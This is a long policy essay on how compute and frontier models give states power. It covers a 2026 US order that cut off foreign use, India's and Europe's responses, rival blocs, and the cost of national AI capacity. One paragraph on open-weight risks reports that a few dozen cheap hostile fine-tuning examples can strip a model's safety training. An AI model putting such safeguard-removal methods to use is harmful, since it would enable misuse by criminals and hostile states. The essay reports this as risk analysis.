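India, Anthropic's second-largest market, was badly exposed. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services had announced a deal to train 50,000 employees on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that Mohandas Pai, a prominent investor, called for a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. That is at least four times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The government approved the mission in 2024, and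 it has so far deployed around 38,000 GPUs. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller open models instead, including Chinese ones.

Others in Indian business were less sure that the country should build frontier models. According to Outlook Business, Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran argued for concentrating on applications. This would be cheaper, but the original problem would remain unless the applications could switch easily between models.

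S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said the government was still seeking access to Mythos 5 but could not wait, and was testing critical software with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable". He didn't explain how this was measured. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that work on Indian frontier models was also speeding up, and that companies which had switched models were unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, training and certification. If so, American suppliers could lose customers for years because of an 18-day interruption.

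European politicians drew similar conclusions. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who described American technology as something others could unplug. The European Commission had published plans nine days earlier to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But its proposed rules would place a strong requirement for European control on only about a tenth of public cloud contracts. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. This was the closest any of these reactions came to a shared facility.

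Thorsten Holz, a German security researcher quoted by The Decoder, said digital sovereignty means being able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, and does not require self-sufficiency. By that definition, a country needs a fallback that works, even if it is worse than the best American model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Using several suppliers could solve the problem both men described more cheaply than building one national champion.

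### Access on political conditions

A government that can cut off all users can also choose which ones to let back in. For five days in late June, only users on an approved list could use Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI released its own next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government.

India's experience suggests that such selection can outlast a formal control. Commerce had already lifted the licence requirement for both models when Gupta reported in early July that Mythos 5 was still available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. Gupta attributed this to American export restrictions, but the remaining limit may have been Anthropic's own policy or an informal understanding with officials. The difference hardly mattered to India, but it matters to anyone who wants to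 challenge a refusal, because an informal understanding leaves no decision to appeal against.

Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer whom Gupta interviewed, said India should ask to be treated as an ally, or at least for a transparent framework, instead of "discretionary access". Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant, warned that case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining tool. Neither described a demand that the United States had already made of India. Even before any demand is made, however, a government that hopes for approval has a reason to avoid annoying the government that grants it.

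The administration has since drawn up a framework for releasing advanced models but had not published it by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as uncertain whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A UN body that planned to offer American frontier models to its members would therefore not know whether it needed permission.

### Reading what passes through

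When an official in one country uses a model hosted in another to summarise a draft treaty, the text goes to the provider's servers, and the provider may keep a record of it. A court or agency in the provider's home country can then order the provider to hand over the record, and in some cases forbid it to tell the customer.

The best-documented example comes from banking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing purely European messages in the United States, so the United States had to negotiate an agreement with the EU to get them. Moving the data gave Europeans some bargaining power, though the United States still received data.

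The same move may achieve less with AI. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. Machines in Geneva or Nairobi therefore offer limited protection if an American company operates them and can read the data on them. Running an open-weight model on locally controlled machines removes the foreign provider. For a ministry that handles sensitive documents, avoiding such demands may be a better reason to want its own accelerators than the fear of a cut-off, which is rarer and at least visible.

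### A lead in capability

A state can exploit other countries' dependence on its AI models by withholding the models or reading their users' data. A state with more compute can also gain power over countries that use none of its technology, by getting ahead of them. More accelerators allow its developers to train stronger models and run more copies of each. Where a model's work has military or commercial value, the state gets more of that work done, and sooner.

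Cybersecurity is the clearest case. A model like Mythos 5 can search software for security flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or exploit it. Countries use much of the same software, so a flaw that an American defender finds with Mythos may also exist in an Indian power station. Krishnan's testers, with weaker models, might find it later or miss it, which would leave India dependent on someone else choosing to warn it.

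There is less evidence of a military lead. Nolan reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, responded to the withdrawal by saying that the most capable models now go into drones and anti-drone systems, and that he called these models the fault line between winning and losing in war. But an army also needs the drones themselves and people who can operate them, and the June withdrawal had no known effect on any battlefield. Similarly, a laboratory with a better model may make scientific discoveries sooner, but rivals can usually read the published results.

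### Setting standards for others

Countries that use someone else's technology tend to adopt its rules. The developer decides which requests a model refuses and how well it handles a language, and companies elsewhere build products around those choices. The UN's scientific panel warned in July that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services risk losing control over standards and safeguards. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that dependence also makes it harder for a country to shape how others govern the technology.

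The history of internet governance may make UN officials uncomfortable. In the 1990s Jon Postel, one of the internet's technical pioneers, planned a global body to regulate it with help from the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Farrell and Newman recount that the US government threatened him with criminal sanctions. It then gave authority over domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation under Californian law, through a Commerce Department contract that effectively gave the US a veto. The US government used the veto mainly to keep other governments out, and left most decisions to companies.

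Something similar happened on a smaller scale in June, when Anthropic and American officials decided what additional safeguards Fable 5 needed before it could return. Their decision also applied to users in a hundred other countries, whose governments took no part in it.

A large market can also give this kind of power. The EU has little compute, but its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who want to sell in Europe, wherever they are based, if their models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Farrell and Newman call this market power and distinguish it from control of a hub. Poor countries have neither kind of power unless they can act as a group.

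### How well compute fits the theory

Compute meets the condition of jurisdiction very well, because the leading AI developers are American and so are the designers of nearly all advanced AI chips outside China. The US government can regulate the developers without help from other states, but it shares control over chips with Taiwan and the Netherlands. Tightly blocking a country's access to chips therefore requires cooperation between governments, as cutting a country off from SWIFT does.

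The institutional condition is only partly met. Export control law let the Commerce Department act in an afternoon, but the order could not separate foreigners from Americans, so it also did harm at home. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could also have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. If Congress clearly brings remote access under export control, and companies learn to check users' nationality, a future cut-off would do less domestic harm and be easier to sustain.

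The most doubtful part of the argument is whether compute has real hubs. Farrell and Newman exclude markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity and buyers need no shared network. Accelerators are also goods, and they keep working after the sale without the seller's consent, but few suppliers can make them, so buyers have few alternatives. A company can easily cut off access to a model on its servers, but the user can often find another that is nearly as good. American power over chips therefore takes effect more slowly but probably lasts longer than power over models, which takes effect immediately and erodes as soon as it is used.

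This kind of erosion has happened before. Britain had a near monopoly of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War and planned to use it to wreck enemy economies. Germany responded by developing wireless. Froman expects something similar now, as countries turn to domestic or open models "even if the alternatives are sub-optimal".

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

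Two groups of countries are forming around rival suppliers. The US-led Pax Silica aims to build secure supply chains for chips and advanced manufacturing among its partners, and to counter China's development of AI. According to Nolan, its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, and India joined at the New Delhi summit in February.

Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg presents it as an exchange among countries that trust one another, in which one brings compute and others bring minerals, talent or capital. To join, a country therefore needs political trust and something to trade. A poor country without minerals or capital would struggle to qualify.

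Helberg is also the sharpest official critic of the UN's plan. He argues that if forty governments each build a national cloud and a national model, they will all copy last year's technology in markets too small to support it, while American companies move on. The United States bought 5G equipment from allies and profited from the software that ran on it. Much of this argument is persuasive, and the modest size of most national AI budgets supports it. But it addresses a much larger project than the minimum AI capacity that Guterres proposed. Helberg also assumes that supply will be reliable. Four months after India joined Pax Silica, the Commerce Department cut off India's users along with everyone else's. Britain, Japan and South Korea were also members and got no exemption.

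Most of the 29 members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are low- and middle-income countries. Mills (2026) writes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that WAICO emphasises technology transfer and development, whereas the West emphasises safety and rights. WAICO's approach should appeal to governments that the main Western-led initiatives left out.

China makes too few advanced chips for its own needs, so it is in a poor position to equip 28 other members. But it can offer models. Chinese developers publish the weights of some very good ones, including Qwen and GLM-5.2, which anyone can run without Beijing's permission. A country that adopts them is protected from a sudden cut-off but takes on a different political risk. Bindra warned that Washington might treat widespread use of Chinese models in India as a geopolitical signal.

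Neither Helberg nor Mills mentions a guaranteed quantity of compute or a promise not to withdraw it. Such a promise would be worth more to a small state than membership, and a shared facility that could make one might attract members from both groups.

### From a lead in compute to dominance or war

Some researchers and officials fear something much worse than dependence: that a lead in compute could become permanent control by one state or company. They argue that because AI now helps to develop AI, a developer with more accelerators can train a better model, use it to speed up its own research, earn more from customers and buy more accelerators. If each round widens the gap, rivals never catch up, and the leader's advantage in cyber operations, weapons design or intelligence eventually becomes so large that other states can no longer deter it. The leader could then stop them from developing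 competing systems.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting the new data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They warn that if authoritarian governments pull ahead, they will gain the means for "repression at home and military dominance abroad", and will be more likely to hide failures that lead to catastrophic accidents. They propose a coalition of democracies to pool energy, capital and supply chains.

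Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, does not accept the remedy's assumption that a lead is safe in democratic hands. He told Nolan's magazine that no country should be able to use the technology to dominate the others, and that he did not want a world split between two hegemons. The emphasis on hosting is also questionable. A data centre in France or India that served Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June like any other, because the order was based on the nationality of the developer and the users.

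If a company rather than a state held the lead, the same steps would apply, but the company would first have to escape its own government's control. In June, Anthropic stopped worldwide sales of its best products within hours of receiving a letter. Froman concludes that governments, not companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. That seems right for now, although a government that relied on one company's models for its defence would find it harder to give such orders.

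The route to war is shorter, because a state has a reason to act as soon as it believes that a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage. Large data centres, which need enormous amounts of power and cooling, are conspicuous targets. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to answer a rival's bid for dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

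Deterrence of this kind needs each side to know roughly how close the other is to pulling far ahead. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI project about to pull ahead may look from outside like any other busy data centre. This uncertainty could lead a nervous government to attack too early or a confident one to go too far without noticing. However, the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that states whose economies and networks are tied together hesitate to attack each other because they would also damage themselves. Farrell and Newman discuss this argument about "entanglement". If Nye is right, the two blocs' efforts to reduce their dependence on each other could make conflict more likely.

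Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that anyone who pauses in the race will fall behind for ever. She told Nolan that this story suits the companies that sell the technology. If European models trail American ones by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not be worth the cost.

The main question is whether leads in AI grow or shrink. Comparable models were available in June, which suggests that no American developer then had a large lead over another. This is weaker evidence about the lead of the United States over other countries, or about what happens once AI does most of the research. The scenario is speculative, but its consequences are serious enough that the designers of a very large shared facility would need to consider who might fear it, though a few thousand accelerators for universities would not raise this concern.

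### Whether better methods and open models weaken the hold

Compute would confer less power if people needed less of it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a ministry that spends $1 million on an AI service this year would pay about $77,000 for the same standard of service next year and $6,000 the year after. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Stanford's AI Index put the fall in hardware costs at about 30 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.4, so better methods, smaller models and price competition account for the remaining factor of roughly nine.

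In January 2025, despite American limits on its access to chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek used better methods to release an open-weight model that rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees such models as one of the few ways for poorer countries to gain an AI capacity of their own, since someone else has already paid for the training.

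He also explains why falling prices don't end dependence on foreign computing power. Most of the savings have come in running models, while the computing power for advanced training is becoming more concentrated. A country that buys cheap answers from a foreign company still depends on others, but for a service instead of hardware.

A further objection is that better methods also help the leader. If a leader has 70 units of compute and a follower has 10, and new methods triple what each unit can do, the leader has the equivalent of 210 and the follower 30, so the ratio is still seven to one. If the leader keeps the methods secret, the follower stays at 10 and the ratio rises to twenty-one to one. Better methods narrow the gap only when the follower learns or invents something the leader lacks, or when both reach a level beyond which extra capability is of little use.

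For many purposes, a model only has to be good enough. One that translates a clinic's leaflets accurately remains useful after a better one is released. Cheap open-weight models therefore protect everyday public services quite well against cut-offs and, if the models run locally, against foreign access to their data. They protect much less against a rival that finds security flaws first, because that protection depends on how they compare with the best model. Scale still decides who leads, but fewer and fewer tasks require a leader's model.

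States that rely on open-weight models also depend on developers continuing to release them. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, but it can withhold the next version, and its government can order it to do so.

### The danger in spreading capability

Open weights protect against foreign control because nobody can take them back. Nobody can take them back from criminals or hostile governments either. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, so export controls can work only at certain other chokepoints.

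Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could do it in minutes. The first experiment included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust, so closed models can have this weakness too. However, a company can watch for such attempts on its own servers and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

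Gomes accepts this danger but opposes relying on restriction alone. He argues that people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or unsupervised providers, so the risk remains and the authorities see less of what those people do. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some people evade controls on chips, but it is weaker evidence about controls on models, and it does not count the people the controls stopped.

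He prefers wide distribution of models, with safeguards in the chips that could verify what the machines are running. Older chips lack such features, and installing chips that have them across the world would be slow. He also considers a more modest arrangement, in which users get subsidised access to cloud machines that the operator monitors. More users would then stay where someone can audit their work, though determined evaders would still go elsewhere. A shared international facility would be such an arrangement, and its operator could monitor users and cut off their access, the same powers that alarmed governments in June.

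## Whether more computing power would narrow the gap between countries

A shared facility would give researchers and officials in poorer countries accelerators they could not otherwise afford. Whether this would narrow the gap with richer countries depends partly on which gap is meant: income, what people and governments can do with AI, or influence over the technology. A ministry could run an excellent health assistant on donated machines without noticeably raising the country's income or gaining any influence over the next model.

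Computing power most directly affects what a country can do, since every AI service needs machines to run on. Its effect on income also depends on how well firms, farms and schools use those services. Its effect on influence is the hardest to measure, but probably comes from having an alternative, since a government that can run its own model is freer to turn down a bad offer.

### Forecasts of income gaps

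Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have produced one of the most detailed forecasts. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start with an assumption about how much AI will raise American productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. They then scale that gain for other regions by three factors:

- exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect strongly;
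- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation;
- access to chips, data and other AI technology.

Because the factors multiply, a country with half the United States' preparedness that is otherwise identical gets half the productivity gain. The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness, while low-income countries average 0.35.

The economists feed these gains into a simulation of trade, investment and prices. In their optimistic case, after ten years AI raises output by 5.4 per cent in the United States, 3.5 per cent in China and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. In their cautious case, it raises output by 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 per cent respectively.

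Both cases assume that every country has full access to AI technology. In this model, Americans would therefore gain twice as much as people in low-income countries even if the compute divide disappeared. A separate scenario represents restricted access by halving the productivity gains of all the poorer regions except China. Their extra output falls by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The halving is an assumption rather than a measured effect of chip shortages, and "access" here includes data as well as hardware, so the founders of a computing facility could not claim that percentage point as its likely benefit.

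The size of the overall gain is very uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI raises American productivity by 1.5 or 4.3 per cent over ten years, while estimates in the other studies they discuss range from 0.7 per cent to a median of 6.8 per cent. AI models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in April 2025, so even the optimistic case may be too low. A larger American gain would raise every country's figures but leave the two-to-one ratio much the same, because the ratio comes mainly from the exposure and preparedness scores that the economists put in.

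The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar ratio. It estimates that, at current rates of adoption, AI's productivity benefits are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing countries, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider use of AI in advanced economies. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises annual growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones.

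Developing countries would still grow faster than rich ones in that scenario, but the difference in growth rates would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted and populations stayed constant, the ratio between rich and poor countries' incomes would take about 55 years to halve, instead of 25. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, poorer countries have on average been catching up since 2000. Based on these numbers, AI could slow that catch-up considerably without reversing it.

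Trade could widen the gap. Remote work for companies in rich countries pays two to four times as much as manufacturing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, and AI that could replace remote workers would close off this route out of poverty. The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank cites one large freelance platform that reported a 39 per cent fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025, but also studies that found no effect or an increase. More computing power at home would do little for these workers, since a new data centre in Manila, for example, would not bring back a foreign customer that had automated its call centre.

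### The five tiers and minimum AI capacity

Guterres's United Nations report describes five tiers of AI maturity and gives the usual level of compute for each, along with the steps to the next tier.

| Tier | Typical compute | Main steps to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Little or none | Minimum AI capacity, a phased national strategy and a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government | More compute, a few priority sectors, better data governance and specialised skills |
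| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters | Larger compute and data systems, money for start-ups and laws on privacy and security |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Hardware and skills to train large models, and frontier research |
| 4, "AI developers" | Large domestic capacity | None |

At every step, a country needs more than compute. To reach tier 1, it needs the other parts of minimum AI capacity, such as skills and data, and a national centre to manage shared machines, find out what each sector needs and lead the training. Guterres also counts storage, a stable internet connection and sufficient energy as part of basic computing infrastructure, which he wants open to both public and private users. A grant that paid only for accelerators would not cover most of these needs.

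He expects minimum AI capacity to be similar across countries at first. That makes sense for a training centre or a test installation, since ten engineers need much the same equipment anywhere, but less sense for a public service. A national assistant for a country of 100 million people would need about a thousand times as much compute as one for an island of 100,000, if people used it equally often.

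A minimum level of AI capacity should also give a country some influence. Guterres argues that officials with technical experience can take part meaningfully in negotiations over international standards. This seems plausible, but experience doesn't give officials a vote where companies or a few powerful governments make the decisions.

### How much compute different uses need

A rough calculation shows how much the main uses of AI differ in cost. An accelerator about as fast as Nvidia's H100 can do around a million billion (10^15) operations a second. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter in a 2025 report on digital progress, puts the price of a cutting-edge Nvidia chip at $30,000 to $40,000, or about $1 an hour over four years of constant use. Adding the server, network, building, electricity and staff, and allowing for some idle time, could bring the total to about $3 per accelerator-hour.

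Renting can cost much more. The same chapter gives Amazon's price for a machine with eight H100 chips as $98 an hour, or about $12 per accelerator-hour. At that price, all the costs that follow would be four times as high.

Suppose a country of 20 million people sets up a national assistant for health and school questions, and one person in 20 asks it five questions a day, for a total of 5 million questions a day. Each question, with its answer and some background documents, takes about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per question.

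An accelerator that is answering questions spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If it therefore reaches only a tenth of its top speed, it answers 3,000 questions an hour. The assistant then needs about 1,670 accelerator-hours a day, or 610,000 a year, which cost $1.8 million.

Seventy accelerators would meet average demand, but most people ask questions during the day. If peak demand is three times the average, the country needs 210. Owning that many and leaving most of them idle at night would cost about $5.5 million a year. Renting by the hour, or sharing machines with countries in other time zones, would avoid much of the waste. But a model that reasons at length before answering could easily use ten times as many tokens, which would raise the cost tenfold.

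Buying the answers from a company may be cheaper still. According to the World Bank, the price of processing a million tokens with a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. At $0.07, the assistant's 10 billion tokens a day would cost about $260,000 a year. Prices are this low probably because companies use smaller models and keep their machines busy.

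**Adapting a model to a local language.** Developers can take the same open-weight model and continue training it on text in the local language. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and chips can reach perhaps 40 per cent of their top speed. With 10 billion tokens of text, one run takes 1.8 × 10^21 operations, or 1,250 accelerator-hours, and costs about $3,750. Sixty-four accelerators would finish it in less than a day. Ten attempts would cost less than $40,000.

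Developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train a frontier model, but 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, is a reasonable assumption. If the accelerators run at 40 per cent of top speed, training takes 69 million accelerator-hours and costs about $210 million. A site with 30,000 accelerators would need more than three months. Experiments and failed runs could multiply the cost several times, and salaries and data would add to it.

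| Use | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model to one language, one run | 1,250 | $3,750 |
| Running a national assistant for a year | 610,000 | $1.8 million |
| Training a frontier model, final run only | 69 million | $210 million |

Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low, but they differ from each other by much more than that. Training a frontier model takes about 55,000 times as much compute as adapting one to a new language, and more than 100 times as much as running the assistant for a year.

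A facility with 1,000 accelerators running constantly would supply about 8.8 million accelerator-hours a year. That would cover about 14 national assistants, 7,000 adaptation runs, or an eighth of a frontier run. Far too few languages have 10 billion tokens of digital text, roughly the content of 75,000 long books, for adaptation runs to use all those hours.

By the same figures, the Global Fund for AI is about the right size for using and adapting AI but far too small for competing at the frontier. An equal split among the 92 vulnerable countries would give each at least $11 million, enough to pay for the assistant's computing for about six years if the country spent it on nothing else. But even at $3 billion, the fund would buy less than half of what is installed at xAI's Colossus site, whose hardware the World Bank puts at more than $7 billion.

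### Why compute may not be the main obstacle

People in poor countries make little use of the computing power they can already reach. In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Slow connections, the cost of mobile data, literacy and language probably all contribute to this gap. A lack of local data centres cannot explain much of it, because ChatGPT works over the internet, and a lack of internet access cannot explain it all, because the figures cover only people who are already online.

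Many others cannot get online at all. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68 per cent lacked a consistent internet connection. Among ten-year-olds in the region, 89 per cent could not read and understand a simple text. An AI tutor on a new national cluster would not reach most of these children unless electricity, internet connections and early reading lessons also improved.

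The World Bank also surveyed 57 governments about what limits their use of AI. The poorer ones mostly named skills and connectivity as obstacles in public-facing services, and data as the obstacle in back offices. This supports the view that other things come before compute, but less strongly than it seems to, because the obstacles in the published results don't include compute, except perhaps as part of "budget constraints". The survey therefore can't show how governments would have ranked it.

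Compute is also easier to import than the other things a country needs. A ministry can quickly rent accelerators in another country, but it cannot rent a reliable power grid or a trained nursing workforce. The World Bank's chapter on compute describes it as the most traded of four foundations for AI, the others being connectivity, skills and local data. American companies supply about 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports, but low-income countries bought almost none of what those companies exported in 2023. These countries may have little use for cloud computing or may be unable to afford it, and the trade figures don't show which.

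Building computing capacity at home is expensive for a government in debt. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. He thinks they should instead improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use existing AI productively.

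Cheap land and tax breaks may not attract private investors either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that how quickly a site gets electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Countries with weak grids are badly placed to compete on speed.

The World Bank's publications differ in emphasis. The 2025 chapter calls compute "a key bottleneck" in both training large models and deploying AI, while the 2026 report suggests that domestic problems may hold many developing countries back more than geopolitics does. Both can be right because they apply to different users. A laboratory with good engineers and a large dataset may lack only accelerators, while a district clinic without a reliable phone signal has more basic needs. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) similarly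 treats the value of AI in general to poorer countries as dependent on which constraints hold them back.

### What local capacity would add

The best argument for local machines is that foreign supply can stop, as it did in June 2026. Local backup capacity looks affordable, based on the calculation above. A few hundred accelerators could run a national assistant on an open-weight model, and fewer could keep only the most important services running.

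Currency is another reason, because cloud companies usually charge in dollars. If a country's currency loses half its value, its bill doubles in local money, which could force a ministry to shut down a service that patients rely on. Owning the machines gives only partial protection, because the government also buys accelerators in dollars. It fixes most of the cost at the time of purchase but has to pay again when the chips go out of date. A grant from a fund, or a guaranteed number of hours at a shared facility, would protect the ministry better than a purchase on credit.

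Foreign companies also have little commercial reason to serve small languages or unusual conditions. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Local developers can do better. The World Bank notes that South-East Asia's SEA-LION models sometimes beat the largest global models in local languages, and that the African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM directly on five African languages.

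But these examples support paying local developers and collecting local data more than they support building a data centre. An adaptation run costs a few thousand dollars on rented machines. Recording speech, digitising records and paying doctors to check the answers would probably cost far more. Guterres's United Nations report gives datasets the same weight as compute, and a facility that offered only accelerator-hours would not provide the datasets, which are scarcer.

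The claim that local machines keep talented people at home is weaker. Outside China, only the United States has more top AI researchers and inventors than India, which lost a net 200 or so a month between 2011 and 2024, according to data the World Bank cites. The United States gained about the same number. Access to accelerators may well affect whether people leave, but so do salaries, colleagues and visas. India also has much more compute than most developing countries, but CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* describes it as short of infrastructure because it produces about a fifth of the world's data and has only 3 per cent of data centre capacity.

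Local capacity probably improves a government's bargaining position. If a ministry can credibly threaten to move its health assistant to an open-weight model, its supplier has a reason to keep the price down and the terms reasonable. The ministry would need engineers who could carry out the move and a good open model to move to, but not a large data centre. The supply of good open models is becoming less certain, as the share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025.

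These points make a reasonable case for a country to control a small amount of compute and rent the rest, but a poor case for building a national frontier model. A government that spent $210 million on one training run would have a model that fell behind within months, and would still need to pay for the machines to run it.

### When access narrows the gap and when it widens it

More computing power helps most where it is the only thing missing. A university in Senegal, for example, might have linguists, a large collection of recorded speech and steady electricity, but no budget for accelerators. With a grant of 12,500 accelerator-hours, worth less than $40,000, it could train a model that farmers and nurses can talk to in their own language. The university would already have done the expensive part of the work, and without the grant the recordings might sit unused for years.

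The service also has to work on the equipment people own. In Ghana, the AI tutor Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. According to the World Bank, pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. At that price, the $1.8 million for the national assistant's computing would pay for about 360,000 pupils to use Rori. Rori reached its pupils without a national data centre, so its results are evidence for access to AI in general but not for local machines.

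Access to computing power can narrow the gap between poorer and rich countries and still widen the gaps among poorer ones. The IMF formula shows why. In a simplified example, the American productivity gain is 100, an emerging economy has a preparedness score of 0.50, and a low-income country has a score of 0.35. Both countries have the same exposure to AI as the United States.

| | Gain with half access | Gain with full access |
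|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
| Emerging economy | 32 | 65 |
| Low-income country | 23 | 45 |

Full access doubles the gains of both poorer countries and brings them closer to the United States, but it also doubles the gap between the two, from about 10 points to about 20. Real differences could be larger, since low-income countries also tend to have fewer jobs that AI can affect. They may still prefer full access, because it leaves them better off.

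The gap widens further if the better-prepared country also gets more of the compute. Governments that subsidise computing time have had this problem. South Korea has given start-ups cloud vouchers worth up to $33,000, which would buy 11,000 accelerator-hours at $3 each, enough for several adaptation runs. According to the World Bank's chapter on compute, strict entry requirements for such schemes can favour established start-ups, prestigious universities and places that already have some compute. An applicant needs skilled staff to write a convincing proposal, and a tier 0 country has very few.

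Gaps can also widen within countries. A Kenyan AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but only businesses that were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice. A city hospital with fast internet will likewise get more from a national cluster than a village clinic will. If the government pays for the cluster by postponing rural electrification, villagers could be worse off than before.

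Large sites can do this more directly by competing for electricity. An accelerator of this kind draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The 210 accelerators for the national assistant would need about 0.3 megawatts, which most grids could manage. A site with 30,000 would need about 42 megawatts, a serious burden in a small country that already has power cuts. The World Bank warns that exclusive contracts between governments and data centre operators could make such cuts worse for people nearby. If most of the computing time then went to users abroad, the host country's share of world compute would rise while its residents had more power cuts.

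## Choosing between grants, rented capacity, linked national centres and a UN-run facility

An organisation that wants to give poorer countries more compute can hand out money, rent machines, link existing centres, run a data centre itself, or organise a joint project to train frontier models. The choice affects how much computing time a given sum buys and who can later take that time away. The table shows who usually holds five of the six kinds of control.

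| Form | Owns the machines | Operates them | Hosts them | Pays | Chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant fund | The recipient country, or its cloud supplier | A national centre or contractor | Usually the recipient country | Donors at first, then the recipient | The recipient, within the terms of the grant |
| Cloud credits or bulk rental | A cloud company | The same company | Any state where the company has a site | The company for credits, donors for rental | Whoever hands out the hours, within the company's terms |
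| Linked centres | Each centre's university or government | Each centre | Each member state | Mostly each member state | Each centre, jointly for the hours it shares |
| One international facility | The international body | Its staff or a contractor | One state, under a host agreement | The members | The members or their committee |
| Joint frontier project | The project or a cloud company | The project's engineers or the cloud company | One state or a few | A few large contributors | The contributors, who also decide who gets the model |

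The sixth kind of control, over the supply of chips, hardly varies between the four options. Under all of them, the chips would most likely be American designs, and the US government could restrict their export.

Schemes can mix these forms. For example, a country that spent its grant on rented accelerators would have only a cloud customer's control over them.

### A fund that gives grants

Under Guterres's plan, countries would propose projects, independent panels would assess them, and a steering committee would guide the fund's decisions. The United Nations report suggests that the committee include donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the recipients. Guterres's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as recipients meet agreed targets. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly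 $3 billion a year, so even the top of the range for the AI fund would match only about one year of the health fund's spending.

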